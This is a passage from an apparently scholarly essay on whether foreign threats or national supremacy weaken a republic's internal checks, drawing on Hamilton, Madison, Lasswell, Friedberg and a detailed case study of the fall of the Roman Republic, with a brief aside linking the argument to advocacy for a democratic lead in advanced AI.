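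If anything, Schlesinger's later judgments suggest that danger, more than ambition, produces the imperial presidency. Preston notes that in 1998 Schlesinger agreed the imperial presidency was dormant, and that in 2004, after George W. Bush had begun his war on terror, he reissued the book with a warning. The United States had kept most of its alliances through the 1990s, when the danger was lower. However, a special prosecutor's pursuit of President Clinton had also weakened him by 1998, so lower danger may not be the only reason the imperial presidency was dormant. Schlesinger was also not entirely consistent. He had once defended President Truman's authority to go to war in Korea, and by Preston's account he continued to think that Roosevelt and Kennedy had used their power responsibly.

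Secrecy disables other checks more than any other part of this mechanism does. Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about, and a court cannot rule on it unless someone brings a case. The harm should grow with the number of agencies and operations that officials hide, regardless of how strong foreign rivals are. This prediction is the hardest of these to test because the best evidence is also secret.

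### Methods of control brought home

Mark Twain described the last mechanism in a story about an imaginary "Great Republic", which he wrote after the United States occupied the Philippines. Its citizens learn to tolerate cruelty to helpless people abroad, and then tolerate it at home. The economists Coyne and Hall turn Twain's idea into a theory they call the boomerang effect. Coyne explained in an earlier article, *Perfecting tyranny*, that many limits on a government stop at its borders. Officials can therefore try out methods abroad that they could not easily develop at home, and they have a reason to import the ones that work.

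Coyne and Hall identify three ways that methods used abroad come home: people return with skills they learned there, government organisations change their habits, and equipment becomes available for domestic use. Their main example of the first is Ralph Van Deman, who worked on surveillance during the Philippine war and became known as the father of American military intelligence. August Vollmer, another veteran, did much to shape modern American policing. Coyne and Hall also trace police SWAT teams to the period of the Vietnam War, and domestic drones to military officers' work on weapons for use overseas.

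Sumner expected attitudes to change as well as techniques. He said that under militarism, military men "learn to despise constitutions" and look down on civilians. He also saw that the new colonies would force the United States to decide whether the Constitution protected everyone it ruled, or whether people in different places would have different grades of rights. Once a government is used to ruling some people without constitutional limits, its officials may find it easier to ask for exceptions elsewhere. Sumner himself opposed admitting the islands to the Union, partly because he thought their people would corrupt American politics.

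The boomerang effect gives the most specific predictions of the four. Coyne and Hall include preparations for intervention as well as intervention itself, so the harm can begin before a war does. They also say the effect doesn't depend on whether an intervention succeeds. If they are right, a state that loses its foreign wars will bring home methods of control just as a winner does, which the theory of fear gives no reason to expect. The methods that appear at home will also resemble the ones used abroad, and the same people or agencies will have brought them back.

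The effect is hard to measure. Coyne and Hall distinguish the scale of government (its budget and staff, for example) from its scope (the range of things it does). A police force could start reading private messages without spending any more money, so a flat budget would not prove that liberty was safe. This is a fair point, but it also makes the theory difficult to refute with statistics. Coyne and Hall say their cases are meant to illustrate the theory, not test it. They chose surveillance, police militarisation, drones and torture because these were being debated in the United States. A proper test would include methods used abroad but never adopted at home, and countries that rarely intervene abroad. Switzerland has no colonies and fights no foreign wars, yet its police also have armed tactical units, so at least some of what looks like a boomerang effect may be ordinary modern policing.

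### Whether law can control these tools

Montesquieu himself gives a reason to doubt that the means of supremacy inevitably undo a republic. He says a free government can last only if its own laws can correct it. He thought eighteenth-century England met this condition because Parliament continually examined both the government and itself.

Sumner also admired England, which is awkward for his argument because England had a much larger empire than the one he was warning against. He praised the English for steadily correcting abuses since the Napoleonic wars and for building an honourable public service. Most men in Britain could vote by the time he spoke, unlike at the start of the century. He answered that the English relied on a trained, aristocratic body of officials that the Americans could not improvise. That may have been so in 1899, but in making this argument he conceded that an empire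 can exist alongside growing self-government at home. Most of the empire's subjects still had no say in how Britain ruled them.

Laws have been fairly effective at preventing personal armies. From 1689 Parliament authorised a peacetime army only for limited periods, usually a year at a time, and the American Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at once. In both countries the treasury pays the soldiers, and the government can replace their commanders. The United States had more than 570 bases in foreign countries in the financial year 2014, according to official figures that Coyne and Hall cite, but no American commander has ever brought an army home from abroad to seize power. The risk of such a seizure therefore depends less on the size of the force overseas than on who pays the soldiers and who can dismiss the general.

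Some of the gloomier forecasts have also failed. Sumner did not believe that the United States would ever give up the Philippines except to superior force, and he feared that the democratic republic would turn out to be "a mere transition form". The Philippines became independent in 1946, and the American republic survived. Sumner could reply that losing interest in a colony is easier than dismantling the army and agencies built to run an empire.

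Laws have been less effective at controlling emergency and secret powers. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to limit presidents' freedom to send troops into combat, but in *The Imperial Temptation* Schlesinger called the attempt to reclaim power in those years "largely make-believe". One likely reason is that a president who stretches the law abroad can often hide the facts or dispute what the law means, whereas a general who marches on the capital breaks it openly.

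Schlesinger still believed that the Constitution could cope, provided that the country limited its foreign policy to its vital interests. Preston thinks this underestimates the problem, because the United States has become a kind of empire with a security apparatus that has outgrown what the Constitution can handle. He considers resolutions much weaker than the powers to declare war and control spending, which the Constitution gives directly to Congress. Coyne and Hall also doubt that formal limits are enough, and put their hopes in a public that opposes militarism. Control of spending comes closest to the method that Parliament used on the army, but it works on a secret programme only if enough legislators know what they are paying for.

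## The view that foreign threat is the danger and supremacy a protection

Legislators find it hardest to refuse money for soldiers or secret programmes when they fear an attack. Some writers conclude that foreign danger weakens a republic's checks, and that a state is best able to be free when it has no enemy to fear. If they are right, Sallust had the effect backwards, and the destruction of Carthage should have made Rome's institutions safer.

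### Hamilton and Madison

Alexander Hamilton made this case in *Federalist No. 8* in November 1787, while Americans were deciding whether to adopt their new Constitution. He argued that if the states split into separate countries, the weaker ones would arm first, with trained troops and forts, to make up for their smaller populations. They would also give their executives more power, since war strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense. Their larger neighbours would soon copy them. Before long, without anyone intending it, every state would have a standing army and a constitution drifting towards monarchy. Even people who loved liberty would in time become "willing to run the risk of being less free".

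He then argues that where invasion is rare, rulers have no good excuse for a large army, and citizens regard the soldiers as a necessary evil that they could resist if they had to. Where invasion is a constant danger, he says, people depend on the soldiers and get used to losing some of their rights. They come to see the soldiers as protectors, then as superiors, and before long as masters.

Hamilton put Britain in the first group. The sea and a strong navy protected it, so it needed only enough troops at home to hold off a sudden landing until the militia could gather. He thought that if Britain had been on the continent, it would have fallen under the absolute power of one man. The United States could have a similar advantage if it stayed united, because Europe was far away and the European colonies nearby would be too weak to do much harm. American Heritage's *Warfare State* cites a similar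 observation by Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1835 that America had no neighbours and hence no enemies.

Hamilton was campaigning for the Constitution, so he had reason to make disunion sound terrible. His British example also concerns safety rather than supremacy. France was a dangerous rival throughout the eighteenth century, but its army could not easily cross the Channel. A state that makes itself safe by conquering its neighbours needs the large army that Britain managed without. The argument therefore supports dominance mainly where a state can get it through distance, wealth or sea power.

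The causation may also run partly the other way. In *The military revolution at sea*, Rodger (2003) compared Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and concluded that sea power succeeded best in countries with open and flexible political systems. If so, Britain's freedom helped produce the navy that Hamilton credited with protecting that freedom.

Hamilton raised the objection that the Greek republics fought constantly without acquiring standing armies. He answered that their citizens were the soldiers. Modern people, he argued, were too busy with farming and trade to fight all the time, and modern governments could raise the money to pay professionals. So foreign threats harm republics partly by separating soldiers from citizens, which Montesquieu also blamed for the fall of Rome.

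James Madison reached a similar conclusion in 1795, when he was a leading member of the House. The Scholar's Stage's *James Madison on War and Liberty* explains that he had proposed tariffs and other economic measures against Britain, whose navy was seizing American merchant ships, and that his opponents accused him of courting war. He replied that no friend of liberty could want war, because war produces armies, armies produce debts and taxes, and all three help the few to dominate the many. He added that war gives the executive wider discretion and more jobs and honours to hand out, and that no nation could stay free while continually at war.

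Madison's remedy was to divide the war powers. Congress declares war, raises armies and creates offices, while the president conducts the war, commands the armies and fills the offices, so nobody can start a war for the sake of running it. Madison was objecting to proposals that would have let the president raise up to 25,000 men while Congress was not in session.

Hamilton mostly blames the loss of freedom on danger, which a country may be unable to avoid, whereas Madison blames it on war, which a country may choose. A dominant state is safe by Hamilton's standard, but Madison would still expect it to lose its freedom if it kept fighting small wars far from home. His warning is about continual war, and a short war, even a frightening one, need not do lasting damage. As president, Madison faced the voters during the War of 1812, and he did not seek a law against criticism of the government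 even after British troops burned Washington.

### Exposed frontiers and strong monarchies

The German historian Otto Hintze turned Hamilton's comparison into a general theory. In a 1906 lecture, he argued that both pressure from other states and class conflict at home shape a constitution. States with long land frontiers needed standing armies, and their rulers raised taxes and appointed officials to support them. England could rely on its navy, so local landowners kept running the counties and Parliament kept its powers. A navy is also of little use against a king's own subjects, because most of them live out of its reach.

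Hintze's best example was Prussia. Its core territory, Brandenburg, lay on an open plain, and foreign armies had devastated it in the Thirty Years' War. In 1653 its estates, a noble-dominated assembly, granted the ruler, Frederick William, money for a small army, and in return he confirmed the nobles' privileges. After war broke out between Sweden and Poland in 1655, he began to collect taxes that the estates had not approved, and they never held another full meeting.

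Poland fits less well. It occupied the same plain and faced many of the same enemies, but its nobles kept an elected king and a parliament in which a single member could block all business. Reformers strengthened the government in 1791, but too late. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. If exposed republics tend either to centralise or to disappear, a historian who looks only at the survivors will overestimate how reliably danger produces strong rulers.

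The timing of military competition matters as well as exposure to it. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Birth of the Leviathan*, the political scientist Thomas Ertman contrasts the German states with those of Latin Europe, where sustained military competition began in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In Latin Europe, officials came to own their posts and private contractors collected the taxes. The German states entered the competition later and built more orderly bureaucracies. Both groups ended up with absolute monarchies, so Ertman's contrast bears more on how rulers governed than on whether anyone could stop them.

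### Lasswell's garrison state

Harold Lasswell extended the argument to air war in *The Garrison State* (1941). He reasoned that because bombing puts civilians in as much danger as soldiers, those who direct the fighting have to manage the whole of national life. They would need skill in administration and propaganda, and would look more like business managers than traditional officers. Everyone would have to work, and incomes would become somewhat more equal, to keep up morale, but power would become much less equal. Though the rulers would probably still call the system a democracy, plebiscites would replace elections, and any surviving assembly would meet briefly each year to approve decisions the leaders had already made.

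Lasswell described the garrison state as probable but not inevitable. Wartime grants of power to the military did not count, because they lacked the permanence and public acceptance of a true garrison state. By this standard, Britain in the Second World War would not have qualified. Its leaders postponed a general election until 1945, and voters then removed Winston Churchill's government.

Together, these writers supply the premises of an argument for supremacy. A serious foreign threat gives a government reasons to keep large forces, hide information and demand obedience, all of which strengthen the executive against anyone who might restrain it. Without the threat, those reasons disappear, so a dominant republic should be able to shrink its army, open its files and tolerate dissent. Some supporters of a democratic lead in advanced AI rely on a similar argument.

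### Why dominance may not feel like safety

The last premise is the weakest, because people can be afraid without being in much danger. Madison told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that "constant apprehension of War" enlarges the executive just as war does (remarks reproduced on the blog TYWKIWDBI, 2012).

A dominant state can still find much to fear. It acquires allies, bases and trade routes, which an enemy can attack without threatening the state's survival. In a 1919 essay on imperialism, the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that the Romans could always find some interest or ally under attack somewhere in the known world. Rome had many more places to defend than in Hannibal's time, though it was in far less danger.

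Rulers may also benefit from fear. Lasswell thought the leaders of a garrison state would need war scares to persuade people to go without consumer goods. Scares that never led to fighting would lose their effect, so the leaders would eventually want some bloodshed. He also asked whether the garrison state might first appear in a single world-state under one dominant power. He did not say whom such a state would fear, but rebels at home would be the obvious candidates. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to racketeers who sell protection, a business that depends on customers feeling unsafe.

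Even when the fear fades, the institutions and laws it produced may remain. Schumpeter argued that the ancient Egyptians built an army to expel foreign rulers, and that the army then needed new wars to justify itself. Britain's Official Secrets Act, which Parliament rushed through in 1911 during a scare about German spies, is another example. The act made it a crime for an official to disclose almost any government information without permission. Parliament did not replace that part of the law until 1989, long after Germany had lost two world wars and become an ally.

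After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain dropped one wartime measure and revived another. In 1816 the House of Commons abolished the income tax against the government's wishes. In 1817 Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial, as it had during the wars with France, this time because ministers feared unrest at home. Peace had removed the original excuse for both measures. The outcomes probably differed because the people who paid the tax had votes and friends in Parliament, while most of the radicals whom ministers wanted to lock up did not. The end of a foreign threat gives opponents of executive power a chance to limit it, but only if they are strong enough to do so.

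### Friedberg's reply to Lasswell

The earlier premises have limits too. Aaron Friedberg wrote *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) to explain why the United States did not become much more like Lasswell's picture during the Cold War. He studied how the government obtained money and recruits between 1945 and about 1961, and how it directed resources towards arms production, military research and their supporting industries. In each area, he says, the serious alternatives to the policies adopted would have required a more powerful and intrusive state. For instance, President Truman asked Congress for universal military training and never got it, although Congress brought back a selective draft.

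Friedberg's explanation is American "anti-statism", a deep suspicion of central power. The Constitution gave opponents of a stronger state many places to block it, and the suspicion was so widespread that some of the highest officials shared it. He traces the suspicion partly to the country's first century and a half, when it faced few immediate military threats and could manage without a strong central government. On this account, Hamilton was right about the benefits of safety, and those benefits lasted well after the safety had gone. A republic that meets its first severe threat after 150 years of self-government may cope much better than a new one.

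The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested another explanation, that nuclear weapons allowed a country with a weak government to have an extremely strong military. Friedberg replies that other strategies with powerful supporters would have demanded far more from society, and that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but responded very differently. The weapons therefore did not guarantee a limited state, but they may have made one easier to keep. If so, anti-statism would have had less success against an enemy that only a mass army could deter.

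Friedberg concedes that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but argues that it grew much less than it could have. He deliberately leaves aside the Cold War's wider effects on law and domestic politics, so his findings do not settle Schlesinger's complaint about presidents who take the country to war on their own. Nor does keeping industry in private hands prevent a government from wiretapping its citizens. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) makes the related argument that foreign policy can undermine a republic in ways other than militarising it.

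### How moderate and severe threats could differ

Hamilton and Sallust could both be right if moderate threats restrain leaders while severe ones empower them. Suppose a threat is moderate when a rival could win a costly war or take a province, and severe when it could soon destroy the state. Under a moderate threat, rulers need money and soldiers but have time to bargain for them, so an assembly can demand something in return. Quarrelling leaders also have a reason to limit their disputes. Under a severe threat, delay could be fatal, so anyone who refuses to cooperate looks like a traitor and rulers can take what they need without asking. With no threat at all, the assembly has little to bargain with.

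England in the 1690s seems to fit the middle case. William III needed money to fight Louis XIV of France, and Parliament took advantage of this to examine his accounts and secure regular meetings. It has met every year since 1689. Frederick William also needed money for soldiers, but he could take it from Brandenburg by force. However, the English Parliament had just helped to replace a king, and Brandenburg's estates had no comparable strength. The French threat is also easier to call moderate now than in 1692, when Louis assembled an army to invade England and restore James II.

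Nasica, in Plutarch's version, also wanted a moderate threat. Hamilton compared mostly safe countries with countries in constant danger, while Sallust compared Rome before and after it lost its great rival. Neither comparison covers the full range of foreign threat, so each can look convincing without refuting the other.

Both views could also be true at the same level of danger, if a threat stopped rival politicians from using violence against each other but made judges reluctant to rule against the government. A study that combined these effects in a single democracy score might find that threat made no difference.

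To show that severity matters, researchers would have to compare at least three levels of danger, because comparing threatened with unthreatened states cannot reveal a benefit that exists only at moderate levels. They would have to measure danger without relying on government statements, for instance by the strength and distance of hostile forces or, as in statistical work on territorial threat, by rival claims to land. Public fear needs a separate measure. *The Garrison State in America* (Fitch, 1985) used content analysis, a systematic coding of texts, to follow trends in the expectation of violence. Researchers would also need to separate severity from duration, since Madison warned about wars that never stop, and to include states that did not survive, such as Poland.

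If the pattern holds, internal checks will weaken both when a moderate threat becomes severe and when it disappears. If checks instead improve steadily as danger falls all the way to zero, Hamilton's view is enough to explain the change. Cases where a rival collapses from internal troubles are especially useful, because the remaining power did not have to raise a huge army or bend its laws to win a final war. If its politicians then start to break rules they used to respect, the loss of the rival becomes a more plausible cause.

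## Whether supremacy caused the fall of the Roman Republic

Rome's great rivals fell to Roman armies rather than internal troubles, so Rome lost old enemies and gained new provinces in the same years. This makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate, but the order of events can still help show whether conflict at home followed the loss of enemies or the growth of military commands and foreign wealth.

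| Date | At Rome | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 168 BC | The Senate stops taxing citizens' property the next year | Rome defeats Macedon at Pydna |
| 146 BC | No immediate change in the constitution | Rome destroys Carthage and the Greek city of Corinth |
| 139 BC | A law introduces the secret ballot for elections | War continues in Spain |
| 133 BC | Senators kill the tribune Tiberius Gracchus | Rome inherits the kingdom of Pergamum |
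| 121 BC | The Senate passes its first emergency decree; Tiberius's brother Gaius and many supporters die | Rome conquers southern Gaul |
| 107 BC | Marius accepts volunteers who own no property | War with Jugurtha in North Africa; northern peoples defeat another Roman army |
| 91–87 BC | Rome's Italian allies revolt and win citizenship; Sulla marches on the city in 88 | Mithridates, king of Pontus, overruns Roman Asia in 88 |
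| 67–66 BC | The assembly votes Pompey two great commands | Pirates threaten the grain supply; the war with Mithridates drags on |
| 49 BC | Caesar invades Italy | Caesar has conquered Gaul; Parthia remains hostile in the east |
| 27 BC | The Senate gives Octavian the title Augustus | No rival remains around the Mediterranean |

### The loss of a rival

After Pydna, Rome acted as if it had no equals. Constituting America's *The Roman Republic* recounts how the Senate split Macedon into four republics that paid it tribute, while Roman troops destroyed 70 towns in Epirus and reportedly sold 150,000 people into slavery. The Romans also deported a thousand leading men of Achaea, in southern Greece, suspected of being lukewarm allies. A state that feared a strong rival would probably have treated its allies better. A textbook chapter, UEN's *Fall of the Roman Republic*, describes the destruction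 of Carthage, 22 years after Pydna, as largely symbolic.

The year 146 BC looks like a turning point partly because of how ancient historians arranged their books. Levick (1982), in *Morals, Politics, and the Fall of the Roman Republic*, notes that Livy devoted his first fifty books to Rome's expansion down to the fall of Carthage that year, and paid more attention to internal problems in the later ones. Anyone who follows his plan will find more internal trouble after 146 BC, whether or not it actually increased.

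The first big constitutional change after Carthage fell gave ordinary voters more power. A law of 139 BC let citizens vote in elections by secret ballot, and later laws extended this to most trials before the people, to legislation and finally, in 107 BC, to treason trials. Nobles could no longer easily see how their dependants had voted, so elections became a stronger check on the nobility, which is the opposite of democratic erosion. A defender of Sallust could call these laws the first round of a renewed quarrel between nobles and commons, but his theory would then predict both the growth of popular power and its eventual loss, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against it.

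The killings began in 133 BC. Tiberius Gracchus wanted to reclaim public land that rich men held beyond the legal limit and give it to poor citizens. When a fellow tribune vetoed the bill, Tiberius persuaded the assembly to vote that tribune out of office. Tiberius then ran for a second year as tribune. A crowd of senators and their followers clubbed him and some 300 of his supporters to death. Their leader, Scipio Nasica Serapio, was the son of the Nasica who had opposed destroying Carthage.

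Carthage had fallen only thirteen years before Tiberius Gracchus was killed, so the timing fits Sallust's explanation. It is harder to see how Carthage's survival would have saved Tiberius, since the dispute was over land and whether an assembly could dismiss a tribune.

If fear of an enemy restrained Roman politicians, it should have done so when serious enemies returned, so those years are a better test. At Arausio in southern Gaul, in 105 BC, the Cimbri and their allies destroyed two Roman armies, killing 80,000 soldiers by an ancient count. The Roman commanders had not worked together because Caepio, a noble, refused to take orders from the consul Mallius, whose family had never held high office. In 103 BC, with the Cimbri still undefeated, supporters of the tribune Saturninus threw stones to drive off another tribune who opposed a land bill.

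The danger from the Cimbri united voters behind Gaius Marius, whom they elected consul every year from 104 to 100 BC, although the law forbade repeat consulships. This seems closer to Hamilton's warning that danger strengthens the executive than to Sallust's claim that it restrains ambition. The effect was also temporary. Marius beat the Cimbri in 101 BC, and after 100 he was not consul again until he had retaken Rome by force.

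The revolt of the Italian allies, called the Social War after the Latin word for allies, came closer to destroying Rome than anything since Hannibal. It produced one major compromise, in 90 BC, when the Romans offered citizenship to allies who had stayed loyal or would stop fighting. But a special court was trying politicians accused of encouraging the rebels, and in 89 BC a mob of creditors murdered a judge in the Forum.

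The allies' success fits the idea of a bargain over military service quite well. They had supplied slightly more than half of Rome's soldiers, and they won political rights when Rome was already supreme overseas. They could do this because they had their own armies and knew how to coordinate them. So supremacy abroad had not removed the bargaining power of organised soldiers.

In 88 BC Mithridates invaded the province of Asia and ordered a massacre of the Romans and Italians living there. Ancient writers put the dead at 80,000 or more. That same year Sulla, the consul whom the Senate had chosen to fight him, led his army against Rome. Carthage had been gone for 58 years, but Rome was now losing one of its richest provinces to a new enemy. The theory that fear of enemies kept Romans united cannot easily explain Sulla's march. Mithridates was too far away to threaten the city itself, but the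 Cimbri and the Italians had been close enough to do so, and Romans had kept quarrelling then too.

In *Roman Republics* (2010), Harriet Flower argues that defeats in Spain, North Africa and northern Italy worsened factional conflict because citizens began to demand that the leading families explain their failures. On this account, some of the conflict came from doubts about Roman supremacy rather than from confidence in it.

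### What the wealth of empire changed

For more than two centuries, the state's largest source of revenue had been *tributum*, a property tax on citizens that paid the infantry. The historian James Tan explains that wealthy landowners collected it and passed it on to soldiers in their district, which reinforced the existing social order. The treasure from Macedon allowed the Senate to stop collecting the tax in 167 BC. Tan observes that elite politics began to settle down three to four decades after the tax began, and to become unstable three to four decades after it ended. *The Economic World of the populus Romanus* makes the related argument that the people remained sovereign but lost their standing as economic and political stakeholders while their empire grew.

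Tan's explanation is a version of the bargain between rulers and taxpayers. It also explains the delay between Rome's victories and the first political killings, but many other causes could have contributed during those three or four decades. Another weakness is that citizens won the secret ballot in the same years that, according to this theory, they were losing their leverage.

The quarrel already involved foreign money in 133 BC. King Attalus of Pergamum died that year and left his kingdom to the Romans. Tiberius proposed to spend the royal treasure on equipping his new farmers, which would take a decision about finance and foreign affairs away from the Senate. Much of the other wealth never reached the public. Mike Duncan, interviewed in The Nation's *What the US Can Learn From the Fall of the Roman Republic*, says that a very small group took almost everything that came in from Greece,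 Carthage and the Spanish silver mines.

Candidates for office often borrowed huge sums in the hope of a military command and a share of this wealth, as corvinus.nl's *Book review* (2016) explains. Cicero reported that in July 54 BC, when candidates for the consulship were raising money for bribes, the interest rate in Rome rose from 4 to 8 per cent a year. Caesar owed so much in 61 BC that his creditors tried to stop him leaving for his province in Spain. He could go only after Crassus, the richest man in Rome, guaranteed part of the debt.

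The Romans passed laws to address the problem. They set up a permanent court to try governors for extortion in 149 BC, three years before Carthage fell, and later tightened the penalties for bribery. In 52 BC Pompey carried a law requiring a five-year gap between holding office in Rome and governing a province, so that a candidate could no longer count on a province to pay off his creditors straight away. There is therefore a strong case that supremacy made elections more corrupt and expensive. But corruption explains much less about the arrival of monarchy, because buying votes is only useful while elections are held, and most indebted politicians never led an army against Rome.

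### Who the soldiers were and what they wanted

Many historians have thought that a new kind of soldier turned corrupt politics into civil war. The Italian scholar Emilio Gabba argued in articles of 1949 and 1951 that poor volunteers gradually replaced property-owning conscripts. In his view, these volunteers made war their profession, depended on their general for rewards, and became more loyal to him than to the state. In *The Roman Revolution* (1939), Ronald Syme had already described the soldiers as the proletariat of Italy.

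The supposed turning point was 107 BC, when Marius was raising troops to fight Jugurtha and accepted volunteers who owned too little property to qualify for normal service. One explanation was a shortage of qualified men. Gauthier (2015), in *Financing War in the Roman Republic*, reports that for several decades most scholars believed a falling population in the second century BC had left fewer citizens with enough property to serve.

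Nearly every part of this account is now in doubt. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), the historian Bret Devereaux points out that Scipio Africanus had called for volunteers in 205 BC, when the Senate would not let him conscript troops. Scipio Aemilianus did the same in 134 BC and got about 4,000. The Romans had also enlisted poor citizens in earlier emergencies, and during the war with Hannibal they even freed slaves and enlisted them. Marius took over an ordinary conscript army when he went to fight the Cimbri, and the government was still conscripting men in the 50s BC. The Romans completed no census between 69 and 28 BC, which must have made the property rules hard to enforce, but that was decades after Marius's supposed reform.

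In *The Roman Army as a Political and Social Agent*, Cadiou (2025) traces Gabba's theory to the influence of his teacher, Plinio Fraccaro, and complains that Gabba never answered his critics. Erich Gruen thought "professional army" was the wrong term for these troops. J. W. Rich found no clear evidence that Rome recruited mainly from the propertyless even at the start of the first century BC. Peter Brunt rejected Gabba's claim that veterans usually did not want to return to farming.

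Direct evidence about the soldiers is limited. Cicero and other upper-class writers call them poor, but Cicero could also use the word for fairly comfortable citizens. Some soldiers took their own slaves on campaign, which suggests that they had property. Most of the recruitment that ancient writers describe is conscription, and the clearest exceptions are private armies raised by men without public office in 87, 83 and 43 BC. It seems safe to conclude that the legions included some landless men, in unknown numbers, but nobody has shown that these men caused the civil wars.

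Even soldiers who were not landless could want land, because most came from the countryside and a farm of their own offered more security than a share of the spoils. They wanted what the civilians Tiberius Gracchus had tried to help wanted, but they also had weapons and a commander. The Senate never created a regular system of rewards for veterans, so they depended on their general and his political friends. That dependence gave generals much of their hold over their soldiers. Saturninus carried a land law for Marius's men in 103 BC. Pompey's veterans had to wait until 59 BC, when Caesar, as consul, pushed through a law for them after the Senate had blocked Pompey's requests for about two years.

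Sulla's march on Rome can be explained without assuming that his soldiers were landless. The tribune Sulpicius, supported by armed gangs, had persuaded the assembly to transfer command of the war against Mithridates from Sulla to Marius. Appian says that Sulla's men feared Marius would take other soldiers on this profitable campaign. They could also tell themselves that they were obeying an elected consul against a law his enemies had passed by force. All but one of his senior officers, however, deserted him.

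These soldiers had not spent years overseas either. They were besieging Nola, near Naples, at the end of the Social War, and Sulla had commanded many of them for little more than a year. The first march therefore fits badly with Montesquieu's theory that distant service turned citizens into a general's private followers. But the soldiers were afraid of losing the chance to fight a lucrative war in the east, which only an imperial power could offer them. ACOUP notes that Roman generals had always promised their men a share of the enemy's property, and that in the civil wars this property belonged to other Romans.

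### Long commands

Service far from Rome explains the later invasions better. Sulla had spent several years in the east when he landed in Italy in 83 BC to fight his opponents, and Caesar had commanded in Gaul for almost nine years when he marched in January 49 BC. In Caesar's case, the link from supremacy to civil war is hard to deny, because his command in Gaul gave him experienced legions, the money to reward them and to buy political support in Rome, and a base next to Italy.

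However, a long command did not always lead to a revolt. Scipio Africanus led armies in Spain and Africa for most of the years from 210 to 201 BC, then came home and gave up his command. Sallust could credit that to fear of Carthage, though Rome had just defeated it. That fear cannot explain why Pompey disbanded his army when he returned to Italy in 62 BC, because Rome had destroyed Carthage in 146 BC.

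In 67 BC a law gave Pompey a three-year command against the pirates, covering the whole Mediterranean and up to 50 miles inland. He beat them in about three months. The next year, another law gave him command of the war against Mithridates. When he landed in Italy with his victorious army in 62 BC, many people expected him to seize power, as Sulla had. Instead, he sent his soldiers home. He had the means to attempt a takeover and no foreign enemy to stop him, so his own choice mattered a great deal.

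Most senators opposed the law on the pirates because it gave one man too much authority. Voters passed it anyway because the pirates were disrupting the city's food supply. A working assembly, voting by secret ballot, thus weakened the rules that kept any one official from becoming too powerful.

### Decline, murder or several deaths

*Epilogue* (2008), in the *Cambridge Ancient History*, asks whether the Republic declined or was assassinated, and looks for structural faults. It rejects moral decline as an explanation and considers the rivalry of a few great men insufficient, since the governing class depended on the voters in every generation.

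In *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), Gruen comes closest to concluding that the Republic was killed. According to Obstinate Classicist's summary of the book (2013), he refuses to interpret the earlier period in light of the civil war that ended it, and denies that any breakdown or moral decline explains the fall. In the generation after Sulla, the Romans held elections, prosecuted powerful men and passed reforming laws, and the old families kept winning most of the consulships. Fierce competition was normal in Roman politics. On this view, the civil war that began in 49 BC destroyed a system that was still working, so historians need to explain the war more than any long decline.

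There is good evidence for Gruen's view that the Republic still handled its ordinary business well. Sulla gave up his dictatorship, and in 70 BC Pompey and Crassus restored the powers that he had taken from the tribunes. But bribery and violence delayed elections so badly that both 53 and 52 BC began without consuls. After the politician Clodius died in a brawl in January 52 BC, his supporters burned down the Senate house. The Senate then made Pompey sole consul, and he posted soldiers around the court that tried Clodius's killer. Gruen may be right about ordinary business and still underestimate how poorly the Republic was equipped to settle a dispute between two men with armies.

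Flower thinks Gruen and his opponents are wrong to debate the fall of a single Republic. In her introduction she argues that it is misleading to treat more than 450 years as one Republic. She counts six republics, and Roy (2024) lists their dates. The last three ran from 180 to 139 BC, from 139 to 88 and from 81 to 60. Sulla's march ended the fifth republic, and there was no republic for most of the 80s. He then designed a new system, which many senators and magistrates never fully accepted. It ended when Pompey, Crassus and Caesar joined forces in 60 BC. On her account, the traditional republic had ended almost forty years before Caesar invaded Italy.

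None of Flower's dividing lines falls in 146 BC. She starts a new republic with the secret ballot, which weakened voters' deference to the men they elected. She also treats political violence as a sign that the system was failing rather than as the original cause. On this view, the crisis of 88 BC matters more than Caesar's career, and the dispute over Italian citizenship matters more than the loss of Carthage as a rival. But historians draw such lines with hindsight, as Flower acknowledges, so the lines cannot prove what caused the changes. She also counts Marius's military reforms among the changes that disrupted politics, which is harder to defend if he reformed very little.

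In *A Companion to the Roman Republic* (2006), Robert Morstein-Marx and Nathan Rosenstein prefer to describe a gradual transformation. On this view, authority moved in stages from the Senate and the assemblies to commanders, with no single moment of collapse, while people on every side went on claiming to defend the Republic. Sulla's soldiers fit this description. A gradual change allows more time for supremacy to have had an effect, but also for population growth, the demands of the Italians and the example of earlier violence to have had one.

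### Refusal to reform

*The Roman Republic*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, emphasises that citizens had to vote in Rome, so after about 150 BC the men who fought and the men who voted were no longer the same people. The Social War widened this gap. The census of 70–69 BC counted about 900,000 adult male citizens, most of whom lived too far from Rome to vote regularly. Supremacy over foreign rivals explains only part of this weakness. Rome had taken control of the Italian peninsula before its first war with Carthage, and it would have faced its Italian allies' demands even if Carthage had survived.

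The German historian Christian Meier thought that the Roman elite could not imagine the changes the Republic needed. Vervaet, Dart and Rafferty disagree in a chapter of *How republics die* (2025), a collection that compares Rome with later republics. They attribute the failure to "reform unwillingness", meaning that leading Romans understood the proposals and consciously resisted them. The history of Italian citizenship supports them. Opponents defeated proposals to extend it in 125, 122 and 91 BC, but the Romans granted it within a year or so once the allies had taken up arms. Voting at a distance was also conceivable, since Augustus later arranged for town councillors in his Italian colonies to send sealed ballots to Rome.

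*Reform Aversion and the Death of the Roman Republic* (2024) contrasts this resistance with the reforms that the Senate and assemblies carried out between 367 and 287 BC. Sallust's defenders could argue that the nobles compromised in the earlier period because Rome had dangerous neighbours, and that after 146 BC they no longer needed to. But organised pressure from people whom the state needed seems to have mattered more than fear of foreigners. The reform of 287 BC, which made the commons' decisions binding on everyone, followed a walkout by the commons. The allies won a lasting settlement by fighting, whereas intense fear of the Cimbri did not lead to one.

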